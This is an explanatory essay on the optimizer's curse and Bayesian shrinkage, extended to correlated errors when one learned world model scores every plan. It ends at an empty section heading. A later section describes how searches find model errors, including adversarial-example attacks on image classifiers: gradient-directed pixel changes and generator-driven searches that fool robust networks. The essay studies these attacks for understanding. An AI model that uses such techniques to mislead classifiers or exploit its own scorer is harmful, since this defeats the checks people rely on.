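# Correlated errors when one learned model scores every option

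## What does shrinking an estimate correct, and what does it assume?

When people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, that option turns out, on average, to be worth less than its estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proposed a Bayesian remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". Before choosing, the analyst moves each estimate towards the value expected before the analysis, and moves noisier estimates further. Statisticians call this shrinkage. It works well when the errors in the estimates are roughly independent. Some AI planning systems take all their estimates from one learned model, so the errors are not independent.

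### Why the highest estimate is too high

Decision analysts estimate a value for each option, such as its expected net present value, and recommend the option with the highest estimate. An option might be a research project, a plan or a sequence of actions. Its true value is the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. In pages reprinted in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), Smith and Winkler imagine a $50,000 consulting job that produces an estimate, when calculating the true value might cost millions. The estimation error is the estimate minus the true value. An estimate is unbiased if that error averages zero over all the studies the analyst might equally well have run.

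Suppose three options are each worth 0, and the analyst's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then the largest of three random draws, which averages 0.85. Since the chosen option is worth 0, its overstatement (estimated value minus true value) also averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler call this average the expected disappointment. It grows slowly with the number of options, from 0.56 for two to 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For thirty options it is about 2, according to Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, which Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

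The general proof takes two lines, and Ben-Haim gives it. Let V stand for estimates and μ for true values, let w be the option with the highest estimate, and let b be the option that is truly best. Then

V_w − μ_w ≥ V_w − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The left inequality holds because no option is truly worth more than b, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than w. Which option is b depends only on the true values, so the error on b averages zero. The overstatement of the winner therefore averages zero or more. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent, though those assumptions matter for how large the overstatement is.

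Options with identical true values are the worst case, since there are no real differences between them to estimate. Smith and Winkler also tried three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ. The numbers they first published for this case came from a faulty simulation. Tim Nieman, a consultant, spotted the error, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published considerably different numbers in a correction to the paper.

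| Gap Δ, in standard deviations of the error | Average overstatement, as printed in 2006 | Average overstatement, corrected | Chance of choosing the truly best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

With a gap of two standard deviations, the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time, but the estimate for her pick is still 0.21 too high on average, about four times the figure in the original paper. Even when she picks the best option, its estimate tends to be too high, because she is more likely to pick it in studies that overestimate it.

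Andrew Gelman, in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), attributes the problem to the forecast, since the decision may be the best one available even when its predicted payoff is too high. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate this overstatement from regret, which they define as the true value a chooser gives up by missing the best option. The overstatement equals the regret plus the difference between the chosen option's estimate and the best option's true value. Shrinkage is meant to correct the overstatement, and it affects regret only when it changes which option ranks first.

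### The shrinkage formula

The correction needs two distributions. Before the analysis, the true values of options of this kind vary around a mean m with variance s²; this is the prior. Given an option's true value μ, its estimate V varies around μ with variance σ². If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule multiplies them, and the probability density of μ after the analyst has seen V is proportional to

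exp[−(μ − m)²/(2s²) − (V − μ)²/(2σ²)].

The exponent is quadratic in μ, so this is another normal distribution, and its mean sits at its peak. At the peak the derivative of the exponent is zero, which gives (V − μ)/σ² = (μ − m)/s². Solving for μ yields the posterior mean:

posterior mean = m + [s²/(s² + σ²)](V − m).

Estimates across many options have a total variance of s² + σ², of which s² reflects real differences between the options. The fraction in the formula is the share of the variance that comes from those differences, and the analyst keeps that share of each estimate's distance from m. With three options all worth 0, the prior variance s² is zero, so the fraction is zero and every estimate shrinks to 0, which removes the disappointment.

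Suppose a firm knows from long experience that projects of the kind it is considering are worth 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Project A has an estimate of 130, and the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 10. The fraction is 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8, and the posterior mean is 124. Project B has a higher estimate, 150, but it comes from a quick study whose error has a standard deviation of 40. Its fraction is 400/(400 + 1600) = 0.2, and its posterior mean is 110, so the firm should take A.

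One of Muehlhauser's readers demonstrated the same reversal with boxes of coins. One box held 50 coins and was labeled correctly. The other nine held 45 each, and the reader labeled each of them 45 plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. Five of those nine labels were above 50, and the highest was 60. Anyone who chose by label would have taken the box marked 60 and gotten 45 coins instead of 50.

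Choosing by posterior means removes the disappointment that remains when choosing by unbiased estimates. Unbiasedness means that V averages to μ when μ is fixed, but the person choosing knows V and not μ. The posterior mean is the average of μ given the estimates. Because the choice depends only on the estimates, knowing which option won adds no information to them. So, given those estimates, the winner's true value equals its posterior mean on average, and the expected overstatement is zero.

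A small case with three options, m = 0 and s = σ = 1 confirms it. The estimates have variance 2, so the highest averages 0.85 × √2, or about 1.20. Shrinkage halves this to 0.60, which is also the chosen option's average true value. The guarantee holds for any number of options, but only if the distributions in the calculation are the right ones.

### What the formula takes for granted

The simple version of shrinkage assumes that the analyst knows the error variance, that the errors are independent across options, that the prior is correct, and that nobody chose the options by looking at their errors.

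The error variance is the easiest to get wrong without noticing. If the firm believes that Project B's error has a standard deviation of 10 when it is really 40, it shrinks the estimate of 150 only to 140 and chooses B over A. The standard error of a sample average can be calculated from the sample, but a forecast from a consultant or a computer model usually comes without one, so somebody has to supply it by judgement.

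The formula assumes independence because it corrects each option using only that option's estimate. Smith and Winkler themselves pointed out that studies of different ways to develop an oil field may all rely on the same guess about how much oil is there. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) reviews two earlier corrections for selection and notes that both assume independent estimates. The Bayesian argument still holds when errors are correlated if the analyst uses their true joint distribution, but the formula changes.

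Shrinking an estimate also requires a prior. Ben-Haim responds to the Bayesian remedy by asking, "Where do you get these pdf's?" (a pdf is a probability density), and several of Muehlhauser's readers had the same worry. One answer is to estimate m and s² from the options themselves, an approach called empirical Bayes. The standard illustration is in Bradley Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*. Efron takes the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 turns at bat each in 1970, shrinks them towards the group average of .265, and compares the original and shrunken averages with the players' averages over the rest of the season. Shrinkage cut the total squared error to 28% of what it had been.

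A chooser would have picked the player at the top of that list, Roberto Clemente, and for him shrinkage barely improved on the raw average. Clemente had hit .400 and went on to hit .346. Shrinkage predicted .294, which was .052 too low, while the raw average was .054 too high. One player cannot refute a claim about averages, but Efron's explanation is that Clemente was exceptional and did not belong so close to the mean of his less talented colleagues. The chapter shows the same pattern in a simulation with nine true values between −0.81 and 1.89 and a tenth at 4. Shrinkage lowered the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 but nearly doubled the error on the tenth. A prior that fits most of the options can therefore fail on an outlier, which is the kind of option a chooser is looking for.

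The last condition still allows choosing on the basis of the estimates, because the posterior already takes them into account. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two examples. A company that tests many different product changes and launches those that clear a preset threshold needs no further adjustment when it estimates their effects. But a company that tests one change repeatedly and estimates its effect from only the successful tests does need one, because it has discarded the failures that would have shown how lucky the successes were.

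### Online experiments, where the assumptions nearly hold

The product tests in those examples are A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to an old or a new version of a product and compares the averages. These tests are very well suited to shrinkage. Randomization makes the estimates unbiased, the standard error can be calculated from the data, the noise in one experiment is largely separate from the noise in another, and a big platform can build a prior from its past experiments. It can also rerun an experiment to check whether the correction worked.

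Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in a longer paper also titled *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, did this at Meta, using 167 experiments that the company had later repeated on new samples. They measured how far each method's estimates were from the repeat results. Without correction, the average absolute gap was 1.280 (in thousandths). Ordinary shrinkage, with one prior variance for all experiments, reduced it by 12%, to 1.121, and their hybrid method reduced it by 21%, to 1.012. Some of the remaining gap comes from noise in the repeats. Interval coverage hardly changed in the 2025 version of the work, where nominal 90% uncertainty intervals covered 92% of the results without correction and 91% with either kind of shrinkage.

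The hybrid method addresses the Clemente problem by replacing the common prior variance τ with one that depends on the experiment's own estimate, V. With a prior mean of zero, the working variance is (V² + τ)/4, so the method shrinks estimates close to zero heavily and barely changes very large ones. In simulations, Mudd and colleagues found that it performed better than ordinary shrinkage when the prior mean was wrong or when true effects had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values were more common than in a normal distribution. With heavy enough tails, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction.

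They also simulated launches that depended on two metrics, such as clicks and revenue, where the analyst corrected the revenue estimate as if the launch had depended on revenue alone. Ordinary shrinkage performed worse as the correlation between the two true effects rose. The hybrid had less bias there, but its squared error remained higher.

Leaving the largest estimates almost untouched assumes that a very large estimate probably comes from a product change with a very large effect. At Meta, the repeats support that assumption reasonably well. The rule would work poorly anywhere a very large estimate is more likely to come from a large mistake.

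Even in this setting, no single correction is best for every purpose. Berman and colleagues ran a simulation calibrated to Optimizely, a commercial A/B testing platform, with 5,700 visitors, between two and ten options, and no real effect for 82% of the options. Shrinkage had the lowest mean squared error when there were few options, but corrections that estimate the bias by resampling the data had lower error when there were more. Picking the highest raw average gave the lowest regret throughout. With few options, cross-fitting was best at removing bias. It chooses an option using half the visitors, estimates that option's value using the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Shrinkage is at a particular disadvantage on short lists because it has to estimate the spread of true values from only a few numbers.

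Cross-fitting works because the second half of the visitors brings fresh errors, unrelated to the ones that made the option look good.

### One model for every plan

Fresh errors are harder to get when the estimates come from a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action and that a planner uses to score plans. The planner pairs it with a search, a procedure that looks for the option the model scores highest by sampling candidates, following gradients or training a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation). One fitted model scores every plan, so it tends to be wrong in similar ways about similar plans, and scoring a plan a second time repeats the first error. The search also proposes the plans itself instead of taking them from a fixed list, and it is guided by the same scores that contain the errors. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse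 Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, measured what can happen in a simpler setting, where analysts fit a model to past data, use it to find a good policy, and then use a model again to estimate how good the policy is. They simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. The standard method still produced estimated gains of around 60%. They found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that optimize decisions with an estimated model and report an improvement. Of these, 53 evaluate the result with a model in this way, and 35 of those 53 use the same model that chose the policy. Fitting a second model on separate data does not always prevent the problem, since they construct a case in which both models share a bias and the false gain can be arbitrarily large.

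## How does correlation between options change the correction?

One model's errors on different options tend to be correlated. This can make the optimizer's curse milder or worse, depending on which options share the error. Suppose a delivery robot's world model predicts that every route will be ten minutes faster than it really is. The best route still ranks first. But if the model makes that mistake only about routes that cross gravel, because its training data contained very little gravel, then those routes rank too high, and the robot may take one when a road would have been faster.

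### An error common to every option

Suppose each option's error has standard deviation σ, and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, somewhere between 0 and 1. If the errors are normal, each one splits into two independent parts:

error on option i = σ√ρ · Z + σ√(1−ρ) · e_i.

Here Z is a single draw from a standard normal distribution, shared by all options, and e_i is a separate draw for each option. The variances of the two parts add up to σ². Any two options share only Z, so their errors have covariance ρσ² and correlation ρ.

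Z moves every estimate by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which estimate is highest. It also averages zero, so the expected disappointment comes entirely from the separate parts. If all the options have the same true value, this disappointment is √(1−ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. With three such options and σ = 1, it falls from 0.85 at ρ = 0 to 0.60 at ρ = 0.5, 0.27 at ρ = 0.9 and zero at ρ = 1.

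Correlation reduces expected disappointment more steeply when the true values differ. For true values of −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment with independent errors is 0.54. At ρ = 0.5, the part of the error that affects the ranking has a standard deviation of only 0.71, so neighboring options are 1.41 standard deviations apart. Smith and Winkler's corrected table gives an expected disappointment of 0.39 standard deviations at a gap of 1.4. This is about 0.27 on the original scale, or half the value with independent errors.

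The common error still matters in any single decision. With three equal options, the winner's error has a standard deviation of 0.75 if errors are independent and 0.88 if ρ = 0.5, so the analyst can be further off in either direction, even though the average disappointment is smaller. The common error also matters a great deal when the analyst compares the winner with something outside the list. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), which models how errors pass through hiring panels, peer review and AI leaderboards, points out that a shift in the whole pool doesn't affect the ranking but does affect comparisons with a bar set in advance. A company that overestimates the oil in a field may still choose the best of its drilling plans, but lose money because it should not have drilled at all.

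Smith and Winkler also consider "value added", the estimated value of the recommended option minus that of the default the firm would otherwise have chosen. If the same analysis produced both estimates, their shared error cancels out of this difference. If the default is to do nothing, which has a known value of zero, none of the error cancels.

### Which correlation makes the curse worse?

In the pages of their 2006 paper that Ben-Haim reproduces, Smith and Winkler expect "positive correlation to decrease the magnitude of the expected disappointment" and negative correlation to increase it. Summaries of the paper disagree about this. In slides about choosing among research proposals, *Optimizer's Curse in Project Portfolio Selection*, Salo, Liesiö and de Reyck report the opposite finding, that "Positively correlated errors aggravate the curse".

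Their example has two options with equal true values. Each estimate is too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability, and the analyst picks the option with the higher estimate. If the errors are independent, she overestimates her choice 75% of the time and underestimates it 25% of the time, so the average overstatement is half the fixed amount. With perfect positive correlation, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overstatement is zero. With perfect negative correlation, one estimate is always too high and she picks it, so the overstatement is always the full amount.

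Positive correlation between the options' true values makes the curse worse, as Smith and Winkler also found. Options whose true values move together tend to be close in value, and the curse is worst when the options are equal.

One formula covers both results. Let the true values have variance s² and correlation r, let the errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ, and let everything be normal. Only the parts that options do not share can separate one score from another, and the variance of those parts is s²(1−r) + σ²(1−ρ). The winner's unshared part averages c times the square root of that variance, where c is the average of the largest of n standard normal draws (0.85 for three options). The errors account for σ²(1−ρ) of the variance, and the same proportion of the winner's lead is error, so

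average overstatement = c · σ²(1−ρ) / √[s²(1−r) + σ²(1−ρ)].

Arbuzov gives an equivalent formula for the case without correlation. These are the results for three options with s = σ = 1:

| Correlation of true values, r | Correlation of errors, ρ | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 |

The wording on the slide is still wrong when a funder chooses a portfolio instead of a single project. If the funder picks the top 20 of 100 proposals, an error common to all 100 still has no effect on the ranking. If the funder instead accepts every proposal above a preset bar, each acceptance depends only on that proposal's own estimate, so correlation between the errors doesn't change the expected total disappointment. It does make the total harder to predict, because the errors no longer cancel.

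All of this assumes that the size of each option's error stays fixed and only the amount shared across options changes. A blind spot in the model is different because it adds a new error to some options but not others.

### An error that comes with a feature

The ranking depends on the difference between two options' errors. If both options have the feature that the model misjudges, the shared error cancels, but if only one has it, the whole error remains in the difference.

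If eleven options are all worth 0 and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the winner's score overstates its value by 0.79 on average. Adding a shared error with a standard deviation of 2 to all eleven scores leaves that average unchanged, but adding it to only ten raises the average to 1.27. One of those ten usually wins when the shared error is positive, so the winning score includes the error. The eleventh option usually wins when the shared error is strongly negative, so large negative errors don't cancel large positive ones in the average.

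For example, companies often run A/B tests that compare several new versions of a product with one control group. Each version's estimated effect is its own average minus the control group's average, so if the control group happens to do badly, every version in that experiment looks better. *Musings About The Normal Normal Model* (Pananos, 2026) shows that the covariance between two such estimates is the sampling variance of the control average. The unlucky control group doesn't change which version ranks first within the experiment, but it gives all of them an unearned advantage over versions from other experiments.

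### Shrinking all the estimates together

Smith and Winkler model all the true values and all the estimates jointly in their Bayesian correction, so it can account for correlation between options.

Write the true values as a vector μ, the estimates as a vector V and the prior means as a vector m. Two tables of numbers then replace the two variances. T holds the variances and covariances of the true values, and Σ holds those of the errors. Each has one row and one column per option. The posterior density of μ is proportional to

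exp[−½(μ − m)ᵀT⁻¹(μ − m) − ½(V − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(V − μ)].

As in the case of a single option, the posterior mean sits at the peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ⁻¹(V − μ) = T⁻¹(μ − m), and solving for μ gives

posterior mean = m + T(T + Σ)⁻¹(V − m).

If T and Σ are diagonal, this is the formula for independent errors, applied to each option separately. Otherwise, every option's estimate can affect the correction to every other option. For example, a high score for one gravel route is then partly a reason to distrust the scores of the other gravel routes.

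### Ten routes across a gravel yard

Suppose the robot's model scores ten routes that cross a gravel yard. Their scores average 3, and the highest is 4. An eleventh route stays on the road and scores 1.5. The prior mean is 0 for every route. Each route's true value has a variance of 1, and its individual error has a variance of 0.25. The model also makes an error about gravel that is the same for all ten yard routes and has a variance of 4.

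The road route is easy to correct because the gravel error does not affect it. The fraction to keep is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the route's posterior mean is 1.2.

An analyst who has measured the model's accuracy only on roads would apply the same 0.8 to the best yard route, value it at 3.2, and send the robot across the gravel with some confidence.

A more careful analyst knows that the error variance on gravel is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, but still treats the ten errors as independent. He keeps 1/(1 + 4.25), or 19%, of each score. He then values the best yard route at 0.76 and takes the road.

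The full formula gives 0.87. It treats the average of the ten scores and each route's distance from that average differently:

- The average score is 3. Since the individual true values are independent, their average over ten routes has a variance of only 0.1. The error in the average has a variance of 4 + 0.025, because averaging ten routes reduces the individual errors and does nothing to the shared one. The fraction to keep is 0.1/(0.1 + 4.025), about 2.4%, which leaves 0.07.
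- The best route scores 1 above the average. The gravel error cancels out of that difference, so the fraction to keep is 0.8, as on the road, which leaves 0.80.

The two parts add up to 0.87, which is below the road route's 1.2.

Here the full formula and the independent one happen to lead to the same choice and give similar values for the best route. But for a yard route that scores 2, the independent formula gives 0.38 and the full formula gives −0.73. If the best yard route had scored 5, with the average still at 3, the independent formula would have given 0.95 and kept the robot on the road, while the full formula would have given 1.67 and sent it across the yard. If the best had scored 4 and the average had been 3.8, the independent formula would have given 0.76 and the full formula 0.25. Getting the total error variance right therefore isn't enough. The independent formula can give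 too low a value to a route that stands out from similar routes, and too high a value to one that is only part of a high-scoring group.

### How much of the common part is real?

So far the example has assumed that crossing the yard has no value in itself, but the yard might be a real shortcut. Suppose the analyst allows for this by giving all ten yard routes a shared real advantage or disadvantage with a variance of 1. The average true value of the ten routes then has a variance of 1.1 instead of 0.1, and the fraction of the average score to keep rises to 1.1/(1.1 + 4.025), or 21%. That keeps 0.64 of the average score of 3. Adding the 0.80 from the best route's own lead gives that route a posterior mean of 1.44, so the robot should cross the yard after all. The choice changes once the variance of the shared advantage exceeds about 0.52.

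The ten scores, taken together, are evidence that the yard routes have something large in common. If the routes had nothing in common, the average score would have a standard deviation of about 0.35, and an average of 3 would be more than eight standard deviations from zero. With the shared gravel error, the standard deviation is 2.03, and an average of 3 is not unusual. Evidence of a large shared factor should worry the analyst who measured accuracy only on roads.

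But the scores cannot show whether the shared part is a real shortcut or an error about gravel. Their distribution depends on T + Σ, and moving variance from one table to the other leaves the sum unchanged. Every row below assigns the same probability to any set of scores:

| Variance of the yard's real value | Variance of the shared error | Posterior mean of the best yard route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
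| 0 | 5 | 0.86 | Road |
| 1 | 4 | 1.44 | Yard |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.32 | Yard |
| 4 | 1 | 3.20 | Yard |
| 5 | 0 | 3.79 | Yard |

More scores from the same model barely help. With a thousand yard routes instead of ten, and the same average and best score, the 1.44 in the second row would become 1.40. The extra routes give a very precise estimate of the sum of the real value and the error, but the split between them still comes from the analyst's prior. Learning about the split requires evidence from outside the scores, such as the time a robot took to drive through the yard.

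This ambiguity is a problem for empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the options themselves, as in the baseball example. Suppose an analyst applies it to the ten yard routes. She takes the average score, 3, as the prior mean and shrinks the best route's score from 4 to only 3.8. This is the usual procedure, but that average may itself be mostly error.

Tweedie's formula, a version of empirical Bayes, has the same weakness. It avoids choosing a prior by adding to each estimate its error variance times the slope of the log-density of all the estimates at that point. Hawinkel (2025) warns that when the estimates all come from the same outcome data, the fitted log-density is too steep. Estimates that move together bunch more closely than independent ones would, and the formula treats this bunching as information about the true values. For the yard routes, with a density centered on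 3, the formula also gives 3.8.

Pananos simulated what this does to a prior. He generated 50 effects with a true mean of 1 and a true standard deviation of 1. One experiment supplied 26 of them, all measured against the same control group, and he set that group's average four standard deviations below its true value. A model that treated the 50 estimates as independent put the mean effect at 3.19 and the standard deviation at 2.17. A model with the correct covariances put them at 1.48 and 0.96. Shrinkage with the first model's figures would also distort estimates from unrelated experiments. For example, it would move an estimate of 1 up to 1.65 in an experiment with one new version and the same sampling errors.

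The covariance model does better because it gives the large experiment less weight than the independent model does, which counts all 26 versions in full. With n versions, the experiment's information about the mean effect is n/(v + n·s_c²), where s_c² is the sampling variance of the control average and v is the variance of the true effects plus the sampling variance of each version's own average. In this simulation v = 2 and s_c² = 1, so the 26 versions carry about as much information as 2.8 experiments with one version each. Even an unlimited number of versions would carry only as much information as three such experiments.

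Pananos chose a four-standard-deviation error, which is very rare, to make the effect visible. Without that error, the independent model's estimate of the mean was reasonable, at 0.90, but its uncertainty was too low, at 0.21 compared with 0.32 for the covariance model.

### Don't ordinary projects share errors too?

Correlated errors are arguably not specific to learned models. A company that compares twenty projects usually uses one price forecast, one discount rate and one team of analysts for all of them, so its estimates can share errors too.

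The objection is right, and errors in these shared inputs can shift some estimates more than others. One of Smith and Winkler's examples is a set of strategies for a research project that all depend on the same probability of technical success. Suppose strategy A costs 60 and pays 200 if the technology works, and strategy B costs 15 and pays 100. If the true probability is 0.4, A is worth 20 and B is worth 25. If the analysts believe it is 0.5, they value A at 40 and B at 35, and they wrongly choose A because the error inflates the value of the strategy with the larger payoff more.

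An error in the discount rate has a similar effect on projects that pay off late. At 5% a year, a payment of 100 in twenty years is worth 38 today, and at 8% it is worth 21. For a payment in two years, the figures are 91 and 86. A company that uses 5% when it should use 8% will overvalue all its long projects relative to its short ones, so a long horizon is a feature with a shared error, like gravel.

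Winkler and Brooks (1980), in *Competitive Bidding with Dependent Value Estimates*, modeled an auction in which the bidders' errors can depend on one another. They studied how this dependence affects the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder to have overvalued the item, and worked out the best bidding strategies. Winkler described the optimizer's curse with Smith 26 years later, in a paper that cites this one.

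In an auction, several people estimate the value of one item, rather than one model scoring several options, but the highest of several correlated estimates still wins. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* attributes the winner's curse to the range of the estimates, arguing that greater uncertainty and more bidders both widen the range and make the winner more likely to have overestimated. Positive dependence between the estimates narrows the range, and the effect can be large. Arbuzov considers ten bidders who bid exactly what they think the item is worth, one of whom has a perfect estimate. That bidder wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in five hundred auctions when their errors are independent. If the nine errors are normal and have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, it happens once in ten. This is because nine such errors behave like nine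 independent draws with the same tenth draw subtracted from each, so all nine are negative exactly when the tenth draw is the largest.

Ordinary projects therefore differ from a learned model in degree, and much of the difference is in how hard Σ is to fill in. In the research project, the analysts know that the probability of success is a shared input and how it enters each estimate. If their error about it has a standard deviation of 0.1, the resulting errors have standard deviations of 20 for A and 10 for B, with a covariance of 200 × 100 × 0.01 = 200. They can do the same for the price forecast and the discount rate, and ask an outsider to check each number. Errors that come from having the same analysts make every estimate are harder to quantify, because a team's habitual optimism isn't an explicit input.

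Correlation is even easier to handle in A/B tests, because the shared error comes from the control group and the company can calculate its variance from the data. The company can also make the correlation small by using a large control group. If the control group has nine times as many users as each new version, and outcomes vary equally in every group, the correlation between two estimates is 0.1. Pananos doubts that modeling the correlation would make much difference at most companies, since experiments usually have between two and five versions and large control groups. He plans to use one version from each experiment.

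Neither remedy carries over well to a learned world model. Its errors come from its training data and from a very large number of fitted parameters, few of which mean anything on their own, so nobody has a list of the features it misjudges. Gravel is in the table above only because it was stipulated in the example. Using just one option from each group that shares an error would require knowing the groups. A planner may also score thousands of routes, many of which share features that the model misjudges, whereas a company might compare five versions of a web page.

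## Why can a search find a learned model's errors?

A search can find a learned model's errors without information about which features the model misjudges. It looks for high scores, and each option's score includes the model's error about that option.

### Noise and systematic error

When a company reruns an A/B test on the winning version, new visitors bring new noise, and the second estimate is usually lower. A search can't build on this kind of noise, because when a designer changes one detail of a lucky version and tests it on new visitors, the earlier luck doesn't affect the new result.

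A learned model's error is systematic, meaning it is a fixed function of the option. Similar options tend to have similar errors, so a route with slightly more gravel may have a slightly larger error. A search that makes small changes and keeps those that raise the score can therefore reach a large error in many small steps.

Write the score of option x as f(x) = μ(x) + e(x), where μ is the true value and e is the error. Then

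slope of the score = slope of the true value + slope of the error.

The search looks for changes that raise the model's score, which is the true value plus the model's error. Far from a good plan, the true value often changes steeply, so most changes that raise the score also improve the plan. Near the best plan, the true value levels off because its slope at a peak is zero. The slope left in the score there comes from the error, so following it raises the score without improving the plan, and may make the plan worse.

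### 10,000 small mistakes

Suppose a plan consists of 10,000 inputs, each set to +1 or −1, and a linear model scores it by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. Every weight is wrong by 0.01, some too high and some too low, with no pattern. A plan's total error is then a sum of 10,000 terms, each +0.01 or −0.01.

In a random plan, these terms mostly cancel. The variance of the total is 10,000 × 0.01² = 1, so the standard deviation is 1. Among a million random plans, the largest error is about 5.

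One plan has +1 wherever the weight is too high and −1 wherever it is too low, so the errors add up to 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. The chance of drawing that plan at random is one in 2^10,000, a number with 3,011 digits.

A step-by-step search can easily find the plan with the largest error. Suppose for now that none of the inputs has any real effect, so every plan has the same true value. The search starts from any plan, flips each input once, and keeps the flip if the score rises. Each flip changes the score by 0.02, and after 10,000 flips every input is set so that the error in its weight raises the score. This takes a hundredth as many evaluations as scoring a million random plans and reaches an error twenty times as large, without any information about which weights are wrong.

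Usually some inputs do matter, and the outcome depends on which ones. In one case, 100 inputs have true weights of 0.1 or −0.1 and the other 9,900 have no effect. In another, all 10,000 have true weights of 0.01 or −0.01, with signs unrelated to the errors. In both cases, the true values of random plans have a standard deviation of 1, as do the errors. The model therefore looks equally accurate when tested on random plans, and the shrinkage formula keeps half of each score.

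| Inputs that affect the true value | Search | Score | Score after shrinkage | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Best of a million random plans | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 100 | Flip each input in turn | 109 | 54.5 | 10 |
| 10,000 | Best of a million random plans | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | Flip each input in turn | 100 | 50 | 50 |

With 100 important inputs, the step-by-step search sets all of them correctly, which is worth 10. It then adds 99 to the score by matching the other 9,900 inputs to the signs of their errors. With 10,000 important inputs, half of the errors have the same sign as the true weight, and the search sets those inputs correctly. The other half cancel the true weight exactly, so the score doesn't depend on how those inputs are set.

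Shrinkage is accurate for the best of a million random plans in both cases. For the step-by-step search, it is accurate in one case and wrong by a factor of five in the other, and this error cannot be predicted from the model's accuracy on random plans. Where shrinkage fails, the search still finds a plan as good as any other. The error does harm when someone rejects an alternative known to be worth 20 because the plan's estimated value, 54.5, is higher.

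### Adversarial examples

Researchers have studied this kind of search most thoroughly with image classifiers, where the options are images and the score is the classifier's confidence in a label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the label wrong. They succeeded with every image they tried, often with changes that people could hardly see. Such altered images became known as adversarial examples.

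Random changes reduced accuracy far less than directed ones. For two small networks trained on handwritten digits, directed changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. Even noise of 1, which made the digits hard for people to read, left accuracy at 51%. Szegedy and colleagues described the errors as lying in "pockets" that random sampling rarely reaches. Other networks also misclassified many of the altered images.

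In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation that uses the same arithmetic as the 10,000-input example. If a linear model has n inputs with weights of average size m, and each input changes by ε in the direction of its weight, the output changes by εmn. With enough inputs, changes too small to notice add up to a large change in the output. They argued that neural networks are close enough to linear to have the same weakness. To test this, they computed the slope once and moved every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that most increased the model's error. This raised the error rate of a linear model that told threes from sevens from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

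Training the deeper network on digits with random noise as large as the adversarial changes barely helped, and its error rate on adversarial examples stayed between 86% and 90%. Random noise mostly cancels out, so it rarely exposes the network to the changes that cause errors. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

Linearity is probably not the whole explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured exactly how networks respond along a straight line through an image, and found that they are less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Using small color images made up of 3,072 numbers, they estimated how many dimensions are filled by the images that a network confidently assigns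 to a class such as "cat". The estimate was about 3,060 for a standard network, compared with about 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. A set that fills nearly all of the space has some member close to any image, so a small change to the image is enough to reach the set. Across 18 networks, those that better resisted adversarial changes had fewer such dimensions, but even the most resistant had about 250.

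More than a decade of work has made networks more resistant to these attacks but hasn't solved the problem. Salvatore and colleagues' standard network classified 95% of ordinary images correctly, but none when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. One of the most resistant networks in their comparison still classified 71% correctly under attack. That 71% is an upper limit, because a better attack might succeed where the tested ones failed.

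Training a network to resist small changes still leaves errors further away that a search can find. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied four classifiers trained this way. The best was 79.7% accurate on ordinary photographs and 62.3% accurate under attack. They searched for images that two of the classifiers would confidently label differently. In each of up to 500 rounds, the search sent 22 candidates to an image generator and shifted towards the ones that scored best, without using slopes. They asked 60 people which of the two labels fit each image.

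Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time, from 48.6% to 51.3%. The overall average had to be 50%, since exactly one of the two classifiers matches any given answer, but the design didn't require all four to do equally badly. Seventeen other resistant classifiers provide a better test because they played no part in creating the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3%.

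### Which of these errors does shrinkage address?

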